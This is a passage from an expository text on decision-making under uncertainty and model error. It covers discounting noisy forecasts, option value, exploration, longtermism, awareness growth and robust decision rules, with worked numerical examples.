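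Much of a model's error can come from a few steps. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examines models that predict the screen in 26 Atari video games and finds that errors in predicted return concentrate at the steps where the player scores or the game ends, even though the predicted images at those steps don't look wrong.

Planners don't always noticeably exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on the task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. It suggests this was probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every step.

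## When should an agent accept a loss now for a gain its model predicts later?

Many long plans begin with a loss. A farmer who leaves a field fallow gives up a harvest whose size is easy to guess from other years, in return for larger harvests that the farmer's model of the soil predicts later. Because the gain is more distant and less familiar than the loss, most of the model's error tends to be in its estimate of the gain.

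If an agent accepts a sure loss *L* for a probability *p* of a gain *G*, the trade has a positive expected value when *p* is greater than *L*/*G*. A project that requires a loss of 20 now and yields a gain of 50 if it succeeds therefore breaks even at a probability of 0.4. An agent whose model gives a 0.5 chance of success expects a net gain of 5. If the real chance is 0.2, the true expected value is −10.

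A larger forecast gain leaves more room for error. For example, giving up 20 now for a possible return of 200 later breaks even if the return has a probability of 0.1. But an agent that compares many possible sacrifices and picks the one with the best forecast tends to overestimate its value, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

### How delay should reduce a forecast gain

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that an agent that cares equally about all times should still act as if it discounted the future, because its forecasts of distant events are noisier.

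Their agent forecasts a gain *t* periods away. The forecast equals the true value plus an error that averages zero, and the variance of that error is *nt*, so it grows in proportion to the delay. True values of gains of this kind have a variance of *s*² around the prior average. The shrinkage formula from earlier puts a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *nt*) on the forecast and the rest on the prior average. Dividing the top and bottom by *s*² gives

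weight on the forecast = 1/(1 + *at*), where *a* = *n*/*s*².

If the prior average is zero, the agent should multiply the forecast by this weight. With *a* = 0.1, a gain 10 periods away counts for half its forecast value and a gain 90 periods away counts for a tenth.

Suppose an agent would lose 20 now and forecasts a gain of 50 after *t* periods. If it discounts the gain to 50/(1 + 0.1*t*) because its forecasts get worse with delay, the loss is worth accepting for delays under 15 periods. If the forecasts got worse twice as fast, the limit would be 7.5 periods.

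When the prior average *m* is not zero, the adjusted gain is *m* + (*G* − *m*)/(1 + *at*), so distant forecasts shrink towards *m* instead of towards nothing. As long as *m* is below the cost, the sacrifice is worthwhile for delays under

(*G* − *C*) / (*a*(*C* − *m*)).

| Prior average | Adjusted gain after 10 periods | Worthwhile for delays under |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 10 periods |
| 0 | 25 | 15 periods |
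| 10 | 30 | 30 periods |
| 20 | 35 | any delay |

If a farmer's records show that fallow years have, on average, repaid more than they cost, the farmer can accept a long wait for the gain without trusting any particular forecast. Someone trying a new kind of sacrifice has no such record to rely on.

The formula also depends on how fast the noise grows. The weight falls by a constant 10% per period only if the variance of the error grows exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson call a heroic assumption. It seems less far-fetched for a system in which small errors multiply at every step. With a constant 10% decline, the limit in the example drops from 15 periods to under 9. The difference is much greater at long delays. After 100 periods, a forecast keeps 9% of its weight under the first formula and 0.003% under the second.

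Another assumption is that distant gains vary no more than near ones. If the variance of true values grew in proportion to the delay, as the variance of the noise does, the weight would be the same at every delay. For aims in the very distant future, the central question becomes whether the variance of true values grows faster than that of the noise.

Like other forms of shrinkage, this adjustment corrects for noise but not for anything the model leaves out. An agent whose forecasts already allow for noise shouldn't discount them for it again.

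### Patience and good forecasting

This kind of discounting should disappear as forecasts improve, unlike a real preference for earlier rewards. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. People who score higher on intelligence tests also tend to make more patient choices, although this could have other causes. More direct evidence comes from a field experiment in which researchers told older American workers how much their pensions would grow if they retired later. The share still working a year afterwards rose by four percentage points.

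Noisy forecasts can also make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that arrives ten periods later, and *a* = 0.1. When the smaller reward is 20 periods away, the adjusted values average 3.3 and 3.75, so the agent will usually plan to wait for the larger one. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, the averages are 10 and 7.5, and the agent will usually take the smaller one. An observer who knew the true values would think the agent had given in to temptation. But the agent's problem is poor information, not weak will, so it has no reason to bind itself to the original plan.

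### What is it worth to be able to stop?

Better information is worth most to an agent that can still change its decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this point for decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

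*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with the example of an owner who can clear a forest now or wait one period and learn what it is worth. If the owner waits, learning the forest's value before choosing can't lower the expected result, as in Good's theorem.

Suppose clearing the forest brings in 40 in the first period and 120 in the second. Preserving it is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, preserving it is worth 300 if the forest contains something valuable (probability 0.3) and 40 if it doesn't.

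| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 118 | 138 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 20 | 174 | 194 |

Clearing the forest is the better of the first two plans, but waiting is better than either. If the owner waited and learned nothing, the best choice in the second period would be to clear the forest, for a total of 140. The news raises that total by 54, to 194. Without the news, waiting would yield 20 less than clearing at once, so the net advantage of waiting is 34.

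Environmental economists use "option value" or "quasi-option value" for the 54, the value of learning if the owner preserves the forest. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment uses "option value" for the 34, the net value of preserving the forest. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* finds flaws in the proof. Traeger (2014) explains the difference in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

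Waiting also limits the damage from a wrong model. It beats clearing whenever the chance that the forest is valuable is above one in nine. An owner who waits because they overestimate that chance loses at most 20 compared with clearing. An owner who clears the forest because they underestimate it loses 34 compared with waiting if the real chance is 0.3, and 160 if the forest is certain to be valuable.

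A trial can protect the agent from spending 20 on a project that would fail. Suppose the agent can first pay 2 to find out whether the project would succeed. It then goes ahead only if the project would succeed, which brings a profit of 30.

| | By the model (chance 0.5) | In truth (chance 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Commit now | 5 | −10 |
| Run the trial first | 13 | 4 |

With the trial, the agent gains on average even though its model is as wrong as before. The project is now worth pursuing if its real chance of success is above about 7%, instead of 40%.

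Dividing the project into steps can have a similar effect. If the agent can tell whether the project is failing after spending the first 4 of the 20, and can stop there, starting it has a true expected value of 2.8. This works only if the agent learns enough before spending most of the money and can abandon the project without further losses.

There is less evidence about how large option value is in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica where uncertainty justified preserving more forest. This effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a chance to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and the payment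 was hypothetical.

### Why an overconfident agent explores too little

A trial is a form of exploration in which the agent accepts a loss now to improve its model. The largest loss it will accept depends on the model it already has. If it would otherwise commit to the project, the trial spares it a loss of 20 whenever the project would have failed, so it will accept a loss of up to 20 times the probability it assigns to failure. If it would otherwise do nothing, the trial gains it 30 whenever the project would have succeeded.

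| Chance of success by the model | Choice without a trial | Most the agent would pay for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | do nothing | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | do nothing | 6 |
| 0.4 | either | 12 |
| 0.5 | commit | 10 |
| 0.8 | commit | 4 |
| 0.95 | commit | 1 |

The more an agent overestimates its chance of success, the smaller the loss it will accept to run a trial before committing. If the real chance is 0.2, the trial is worth 16 to any agent that would otherwise commit. An agent that puts the chance at 0.5 would accept a loss of at most 10 to run it. One that puts the chance at 0.95 would not accept a loss of 2, because it expects the trial to confirm what it already believes. It would commit without the trial and lose 10 on average.

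A confidently pessimistic agent has the same problem. If it puts the chance of success at 0.05, it won't accept a loss of 2 to run the trial, although the trial would bring it an average net gain of 4. Like the investors who stay out of the stock market, it avoids losses but never discovers the gains it is missing.

Exploration is easier to justify if the agent can use the result many times. Ba's worker could test the colleague's model with about six periods of harder work, each lowering the worker's payoff by 0.5 if the colleague is wrong and raising it by 0.5 if the colleague is right. If the worker then has another 108 periods to use what they learn, the test is worthwhile if they give the colleague's model a probability above 5%. With only 12 further periods, that probability must be above 25%. A worker who gives the colleague's model no chance won't accept any loss to test it, however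 long the benefit would last.

A short planning horizon also discourages exploration, because exploring often means giving up reward now for a benefit later. An agent that considers only the next reward never gives up any of it to gain information. If an agent heavily discounts the value of exploration because its forecasts are noisy, it may explore too little to improve them. The discount is also poorly suited to exploration, since a trial is often worth more when the model is worse.

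### When the short view is the mistake

An action can also bring a certain gain now and an uncertain loss later. Caution about distant forecasts can then lead the agent into harm, because it gives the predicted loss too little weight. Killing sparrows saved grain before the insects multiplied, and the heart drugs suppressed extra beats before anyone had counted the deaths.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving means a loss of 2, and hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. Most potholes are minor, with an average loss of 1, and this one is hard to see, so the driver gives the forecast a weight of only 0.1. On average, the driver will estimate the loss from hitting it at 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3, which is less than the loss from swerving, and so will usually drive into the pothole. The estimate is sensible given the information, and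 the same rule would work well across many potholes, but it fails in the rare case where the pothole is dangerous.

A favorable prior can make a delayed harm look like a benefit. If effects of some kind are worth 1 on average and *a* = 0.1, an effect actually worth −1 will, on average, seem neutral when it is 10 periods away and good when it is further away.

A short planning horizon can do harm even when the agent's model is perfect. Suppose irrigating a field with slightly salty water adds 5 tons to the harvest in each of the first six years, but salt buildup in the soil then reduces it by 10 tons in each of the next ten. The net loss is 70 tons. A farmer who knows this but plans with a discount factor of 0.8 will value irrigation at about +7 tons and go ahead. With a factor of 0.9, the value is about −11 tons.

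Now suppose the farmer doesn't know about the salt and sensibly begins with a three-year trial on one field. The harvest rises by 5 tons a year, as the farmer's model predicts. A model that included the salt would predict the same three harvests, so the trial provides no evidence about which model is correct. The farmer may well become more confident and irrigate the whole farm.

A trial can rule out a delayed harm only if it lasts long enough for the harm to appear, or if it measures an early sign such as salt in the soil. The farmer has to suspect the harm already to know which sign to measure. An action can also seem more reversible than it is. The farmer can easily turn off the water after three years, but doing so doesn't remove the salt.

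Waiting is also not always the cautious choice. The OECD points out that in climate change decisions, nobody can undo either the money spent on cutting emissions or the warming that happens while governments wait. In the project example, the predicted value of the trial is 8 higher than that of committing at once. If the delay itself did more than 8 worth of damage, committing at once would have the higher predicted value. The case for small steps therefore depends on how much the agent could lose by acting too early compared with acting too late.

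### Sacrifices for the very distant future

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests this view by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Choosing the research means giving up those 10,000 healthy years now, which serve as the unit of value below.

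Tarsney deliberately uses figures unfavorable to the research. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The $1 million pays for 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ hours of work in that period, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2 in 100 trillion.

The benefit lasts only until some later event makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Another catastrophe could destroy civilization, or another intelligent species could take humanity's place. If such events occur at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has occurred after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). Multiplying later benefits by this chance has the same effect as applying a constant annual discount factor.

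If humanity stays on Earth and is no better off than today, civilization produces 600,000 units of value a year. The research is then worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 = 0.000000012 units for every year the difference lasts. To match the health programs, the difference has to last about 83 million years on average, so *r* has to be below 0.000000012.

In Tarsney's other model, people start settling other stars after a thousand years. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so over much of the range of *r*, the research becomes about 10,000 times as valuable if nullifying events are ten times rarer. The research is better than the health programs if *r* is below 0.000135, which means fewer than about one event every 7,400 years.

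| Average time between nullifying events | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows which row is correct. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within about five years, and Tarsney knows of no comparable data on forecasts more than a century ahead. He considers an *r* below 0.000135 plausible but not obvious. Less pessimistic assumptions would also give much more favorable figures for a civilization that stays on Earth. If the $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and a future Earth supported a hundred times as much value as today, *r* would only have to be below 0.006.

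Uncertainty about *r* favors the research, because its expected value comes mostly from the best cases. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is a millionth or less. Those cases alone make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programs.

This connects to the earlier discount formula. If an agent's uncertainty about *r* follows an exponential distribution with mean *a*, the average of *e*^(−*rt*) is exactly 1/(1 + *at*). With *a* = 0.001, a benefit 10,000 years away has a weight of 9%, compared with 0.005% if the agent were certain that *r* was 0.001. Nearly all of that 9% comes from the possibility that *r* is much smaller than its average.

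On some reasonable views, the advantage of the research depends on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Tarsney suspects that expected value may be a bad guide when it depends on such tiny chances of enormous gains. On more optimistic views of the same facts, the probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more. He concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one. He also thinks longtermists may have reason to plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions, because if one nullifying event occurs every 100,000 years, 99% of the research's value comes in the first million.

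### What if the distant effects could go either way?

Tarsney's model assumes that the research makes survival more likely and that survival is good. James Lenman raised a more basic doubt in 2000. According to *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, he argued that we have almost no idea what the actual consequences of our actions will be, and that this is a problem for any theory that judges actions by their consequences.

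Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that many of these cases are harmless. Leaving home a minute later may change the rest of history, as in Hájek's pub example. But we have no more reason to think that leaving late will lead to a tyrant than that leaving early will, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in the expected value.

Suppose a kind act has a near benefit of 1 and a distant effect of either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000, with equal probability. Its expected value is 1, so the agent should do it. But its actual value depends almost entirely on the distant effect, so the act will turn out badly half the time. Greaves's reply therefore supports choosing by expected value, but it doesn't make the results predictable.

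The reply works only if the probabilities balance very precisely. If the chance of the bad effect were 50.0001% instead of 50%, the expected value of the act would be −1. Greaves accepts that in "complex" cases the agent has real but inconclusive reasons both for expecting good distant effects and for expecting bad ones, and can't assume that they balance. Saving children's lives, for example, changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this helps future people and that it harms them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than Greaves believes.

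Greaves also argues in lecture slides that cluelessness is just as bad for other plausible moral theories, since they too give weight to consequences. This is a fair reply to the claim that cluelessness counts against consequentialism alone, but an agent who cares about consequences still faces the same difficulty.

Defenders of long-run aims can try to choose actions whose distant effects are easier to predict. Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction may be a better aim than reforming institutions, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it without our help, while extinction tends to last. He also thinks the obstacle is knowledge rather than power. Actions with an enormous true expected value almost certainly exist, but we may be unable to recognize them. For example, someone who knew the real chances of every outcome could write instructions for world leaders and include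 enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions.

Option value is another reason to prevent extinction. Survivors can learn and correct their mistakes, much as the owner who keeps the forest can still clear it later. But the forest is worth keeping only because the owner will choose well after learning its value, and the argument for survival likewise assumes that later generations will use their options well enough.

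People sometimes benefit others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake, which William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives as a reason for optimism about the future. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this observation but reply that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects and the side effects of what people do for themselves and their families are more likely to be bad.

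If they are right, the prior average for unintended effects is below zero. In the earlier example, lowering that average from 0 to −10 shortened the longest acceptable delay from 15 periods to 10. Over very long delays, noise leaves any particular forecast with almost no weight unless the variation in true values also grows, so the prior average matters more. An agent considering a sacrifice for the distant future then has to decide, from very few past cases, whether such actions tend to do good.

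## How can an agent allow for what its model leaves out?

Every decision table is a simplified version of a fuller one. The forager's table has columns for a paddy straw and a death cap, but none for how much of the mushroom the forager eats or how far away the nearest doctor is. Leonard Savage, who gave the expected-value rule its best-known modern form, called a simplified table a small world. An agent has to use one because nobody could write out the full table. But the best action in the small table may not be the best in the full one, so an agent that knows this may want to choose a more cautious action than the one with the highest expected value in its table.

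### How splitting a state can reverse a choice

Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to sow early or late, and thinks a wet spring and a dry one are equally likely.

| Action | Wet spring (0.5) | Dry spring (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sow early | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Sow late | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The farmer then remembers that some wet springs bring a late frost, which kills early seedlings.

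| Action | Wet, no frost (0.3) | Wet, late frost (0.2) | Dry spring (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sow early | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sow late | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The small table gave the wrong answer because the farmer filled in the first cell by picturing a typical wet spring. Early sowing averages 8 across all wet springs, and with 8 in that cell, two columns would have been enough. But the farmer can't work out that average without thinking about frost.

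Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, prove that an agent can safely ignore part of the full table under certain conditions. If *r* is the value of the part the agent considers and *s* the value of the part it ignores, the total value must have the form

*r* + *s* + *krs*,

where *k* is a constant and both 1 + *kr* and 1 + *ks* are always positive. If *k* is zero, the two values simply add up and nothing more is necessary. A farmer who also owns a shop can choose a sowing date without thinking about the shop, even if the weather affects both. Frost breaks this condition, because the damage it does depends on when the farmer sowed.

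If *k* is not zero, the uncertainties in the two parts must also be independent. Suppose the farmer's income is the harvest multiplied by a price that averages 1. If the price is independent of the weather, the first table gives the right answer. But if the price is 0.5 after a wet spring and 1.5 after a dry one, early sowing earns 6 on average and late sowing earns 7.

*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* argues that when small worlds are not independent, Savage's axioms no longer support maximizing expected value within each one. They support other rules, including one that weighs the average result against its variance. Some choices that look irrational in a small table may therefore be sensible in the full one.

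Savage was dissatisfied with his own account of when a small world is good enough, because he saw no way to check it without taking the full table much too seriously. Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage also thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore calls a world small if the agent can examine in advance the implications of everything it might later learn. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains this with a proverb Savage used, "Look before you leap".

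Binmore reads Savage as expecting people to start with gut feelings, work out what they would believe after each possible discovery, and revise until all these beliefs were consistent. Nobody can finish this job in a large world, so when an agent meets something it had not thought through, it may be reasonable to rethink its probabilities instead of mechanically updating them.

### How should beliefs change when the list of states grows?

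The farmer who remembers the frost adds a possibility to the model without making a new observation. Philosophers call this kind of change awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* that an agent may leave out a possibility because it lacks the concept or because it is absent-minded, and that the line between the two is far from sharp.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways an agent's awareness can grow. Refinement splits a state already on the agent's list, such as a wet spring, into one with frost and one without. Expansion adds a state that nothing on the list covered, such as a third kind of mushroom. The usual rule for learning from evidence covers neither, because it only moves probability among states already on the list.

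Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same in these cases. The forager thought a paddy straw four times as likely as a death cap. If the forager learns of a third species and gives it a probability of 0.1, the paddy straw should get 0.72 and the death cap 0.18. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the third species should get.

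Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios can reasonably change. In their example, someone wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the difficulty of the language matters too. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the film is probably easy to follow, and the person associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the person first thought thrillers and comedies equally likely, and now gives easy language a probability of 0.8. If thrillers make up 70% of easy films but 30% of hard ones, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62, although the person has learned nothing new about the film.

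A defender of the rule could say that the agent's awareness first grew without changing the ratio, and that the agent then revised the ratio in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing would prompt the second step. They accept that the ratios should stay the same when the discovery has no bearing on them, but this condition makes the rule much weaker, since the agent must first judge whether the discovery is relevant.

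Others have also found the rule too simple. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend it to cover discoveries that rule out states the agent had thought possible. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction makes the general version work. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, says that philosophers still lack a satisfactory account.

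### Can an agent assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of"?

An agent could prepare for surprises by adding a "catch-all" possibility to its model, covering everything it has left out. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that such a possibility is well defined. To understand it, the agent seems to need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones it has listed, and it has no access to that set. They accept that people may have beliefs about a catch-all, but deny that rationality obviously requires them.

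de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory handles awareness growth well. On this view all growth is refinement. When the forager learns of a third species, "some other mushroom" splits into that species and whatever others remain.

A catch-all for unlisted events seems coherent enough to be useful, and experience can suggest its probability. Steele and Stefánsson describe one proposal that bases it on how often the agent has overlooked things before. But a probability alone doesn't help the agent choose. Suppose the farmer, still unaware of frost, reserves a probability of 0.1 for unlisted events. The listed events now give early sowing an expected lead of 0.9 points instead of 1. Late sowing has the higher expected value only if the farmer expects it to do more than 9 points better than early sowing when something unlisted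 happens. If the farmer has no idea which action would suffer more, adding the catch-all doesn't change the choice.

The farmer may have some idea, however. *Beyond Uncertainty* discusses the puzzle that agents can't foresee particular surprises but seem to learn where surprises are likely. A crop the farmer's neighbors have grown for decades probably has fewer hidden faults than one nobody in the district has tried. The farmer therefore has a reason to enter a lower value for the new crop in the catch-all column, but still doesn't know how much lower it should be.

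### When no hypothesis on the list can be true

An agent may be unable, even in principle, to include the true hypothesis among those it considers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts a player who can hold an entire video game in his head with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to include Emmy and the model in her head.

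Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence. Proofs that it works well commonly assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true hypothesis some probability. Even without this assumption, if an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1%, the probability it assigns to the whole record of evidence is at least 1% of what that hypothesis assigns, however long the record. So the agent's predictions never fall more than a fixed amount behind those of the best hypothesis on its list.

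The guarantee doesn't cover how good that hypothesis is. *Embedded Agency* notes that without realizability, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, the agent can misidentify causes, and its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

A coin can produce the swings. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which gives the agent odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. Eventually the lead changes, and the agent becomes just as sure of the other. Whenever it is this sure, it would risk $1 to win $0.90 on the side it favors, expecting to gain 14 cents per bet but losing 5 cents on average.

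Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, predicts nearly as well as any computer program. But according to *Embedded Agency*, all existing proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is one of those it considers.

### Choosing for the worst of several models

The simplest cautious rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1950. The agent lists several models and finds each action's lowest expected value under any of them. It then chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.

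The rule would have helped the government that killed birds to save grain, if the government had also listed a model that included insects. That model never predicts a higher yield than the original one, so it sets the worst case. Under the rule, the government would therefore kill 25% of the birds, the share at which the model with insects predicts the highest yield. Compared with killing every bird, this lowers the yield from 120 to 105 if the insects don't matter, and raises it from 80 to 102.5 if they do. A government that averaged the two models instead would still kill every bird unless it gave the model with insects a probability above 25%.

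The rule's result depends on which models are on the list. For each action, it counts only the most pessimistic model, even if hardly anyone believes it. If an official adds a far-fetched model in which killing any birds spreads a ruinous disease, a government following the rule must not kill any. If the list includes every possible set of probabilities, the agent compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes.

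### A penalty for straying from the model

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule under which far-fetched models count for less. The agent has one reference model, *q*. For each action it looks for the alternative probabilities, *p*, that make the action look worst, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance between *p* and *q*. The score of an action is the minimum over *p* of

(average value under *p*) + λ × *R*(*p*, *q*).

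*R* is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence from earlier, with *p* in the role of the real probabilities. The penalty weight λ expresses how much the agent trusts its model. A low λ makes distant alternatives cheap, so the agent is more cautious. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a formula that avoids searching through the alternatives:

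score = −λ × ln(average under *q* of *e*^(−value/λ)).

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 10 with a chance of 0.9 and loses 50 with a chance of 0.1. The bet's expected value is 4. With λ = 20, the average inside the logarithm is 0.9 × *e*^(−0.5) + 0.1 × *e*^(2.5) = 1.764, and the score is −20 × ln(1.764), or about −11.4, so the agent refuses the bet. With λ = 200, the score is about 3.1, and the agent takes it. The table splits each score into its two parts.

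| Penalty weight λ | Chance of loss in the alternative model | Average value under it | Penalty | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | −31.43 | 20.08 | −11.35 | refuse |
| 50 | 0.27 | −6.17 | 5.74 | −0.43 | refuse |
| 100 | 0.17 | −0.10 | 2.20 | 2.10 | take |
| 200 | 0.13 | 2.17 | 0.95 | 3.12 | take |
| no limit | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | take |

The choice changes at a weight of about 96. The sure 2 scores 2 at every weight.

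The weight is in the same units as the values, so its effect depends on its size relative to the stakes. If every amount in the example were ten times as large, an agent with λ = 200 would give the bet a score of about −114 and refuse it. A hundred independent bets have a hundred times the score of one, so an agent that refuses one bet also refuses a hundred. That is reasonable to the extent that the agent fears model error, which doesn't cancel over many bets as luck does.

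The choice of distance also matters. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also consider a squared measure, under which the score is usually the expected value minus the variance divided by 2λ. The bet has a variance of 324, so it scores about 3.2 with λ = 200, almost the same as before, but −4.1 with λ = 20. With λ = 90, the agent would take the bet under this measure but refuse it under relative entropy.

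### Doubting every model on a list

An agent often has several serious models and suspects that all of them are wrong. Bocconi University's *When models are wrong* gives the example of a government that has to set a carbon tax using climate scenarios from different scientific communities. The worst-case rule accounts for disagreement between the models but assumes that one of them is right. The penalty rule allows for error but starts from a single model.

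Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine the two. In the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published online in 2025, their criterion measures the distance from an alternative to the nearest model on the list. When relative entropy is the distance measure, this means calculating the penalty score under each listed model and taking the lowest.

The combined criterion can be stricter than either rule alone. Suppose the agent has three models of the bet, with chances of loss of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. Under the worst-case rule, the bet is worth 2.8, its expected value in the 0.12 model, so the agent takes it. With λ = 200 and only the 0.10 model, the bet is worth 3.1, and the agent also takes it. Under the combined criterion, the bet is worth about 1.8, so the agent takes the sure 2 instead.

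Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings of the agent's options. The first places one action above another only if every model on the list supports this, after allowing for error, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks every pair, because the agent must eventually choose. The two are connected by an axiom called caution. Under this axiom, the agent chooses a sure thing over an uncertain action unless the first ranking places the uncertain action at least as high.

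An agent that rejects this axiom can combine the scores less pessimistically, for instance by averaging them. With equal weights, the three scores average about 3.8 and the agent takes the bet. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that its model is the closest to the truth. It can't be the probability that the model is true, since the agent suspects that none of them is.

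### What the cautious rules still miss

Relative entropy is infinite whenever *p* assigns positive probability to an event to which *q* assigns zero. An agent using the penalty rule therefore never considers outcomes that its reference model gives zero probability. Suppose the bet could also leave the agent owing 1,000, but the reference model rules this out. The scores remain −11.4 and 3.1, however likely that loss really is. If the model gave it a probability of one in a million, the score with λ = 20 would fall to about −724, while the score with λ = 200 would hardly change.

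For Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, this restriction follows from an axiom that the agent must be indifferent between two actions if they have the same results in every state that the listed models allow. Dropping the axiom permits measures of distance that put a finite penalty on outcomes the listed models don't allow. The agent would still have to include those outcomes in its table, and it can't include something it has never thought of.

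The bird campaign shows a different limit of the penalty rule. The government's original model has no element of chance, so the rule leaves its forecasts unchanged at every λ, and even a very fearful government would kill every bird. Adding uncertain weather wouldn't help if the weather affected every yield equally. The penalty depends on how an action's value varies across the states in the model, so it doesn't help when the model wrongly treats an action as safe.

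The same applies to the "sure" alternative. A farmer who plants the usual crop instead of a new one may be relying on an equally faulty model of the soil.

An agent can guard against some dangers without identifying them. Keeping to actions close to familiar ones limits the largest error *e* in the earlier guarantee, and taking small, reversible steps can reveal a fault before it does much damage.

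### What caution costs and how much to have

If the reference model is right, an agent that refuses the bet gives up 2 on average each time, or 200 over a hundred bets. If the real chance of loss is 0.2, refusing saves 4 on average each time. Taking and refusing the bet are equally good when the chance of loss is about 0.13.

The theory treats λ as a measure of the agent's fear and doesn't fix its size. Each value of λ leads the agent to guard against a particular alternative model, and one sensible check is whether past results have already made that model implausible. Suppose the agent has seen 20 similar bets, two of which lost. With λ = 20, it guards against a 69% chance of loss. That seems far too cautious, because two or fewer losses would then occur less than once in ten million times. With λ = 50, the chance of loss is 27%, and two or fewer losses would occur about 6% of the time.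 With λ = 100, the chance is 17%, and two or fewer losses would occur about 32% of the time, so the record gives little reason to dismiss that model.

If the agent had seen 200 bets with 20 losses, even the 17% model would look doubtful, since it would produce so few losses less than 1% of the time. The agent could then raise λ further. Lanzani's agent similarly worries less while its model fits well. The check can detect only faults that would have appeared in the record. A farmer three years into irrigating with salty water has an excellent record, so the check would support less caution even as salt builds up in the soil.

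### Is caution just another prior?

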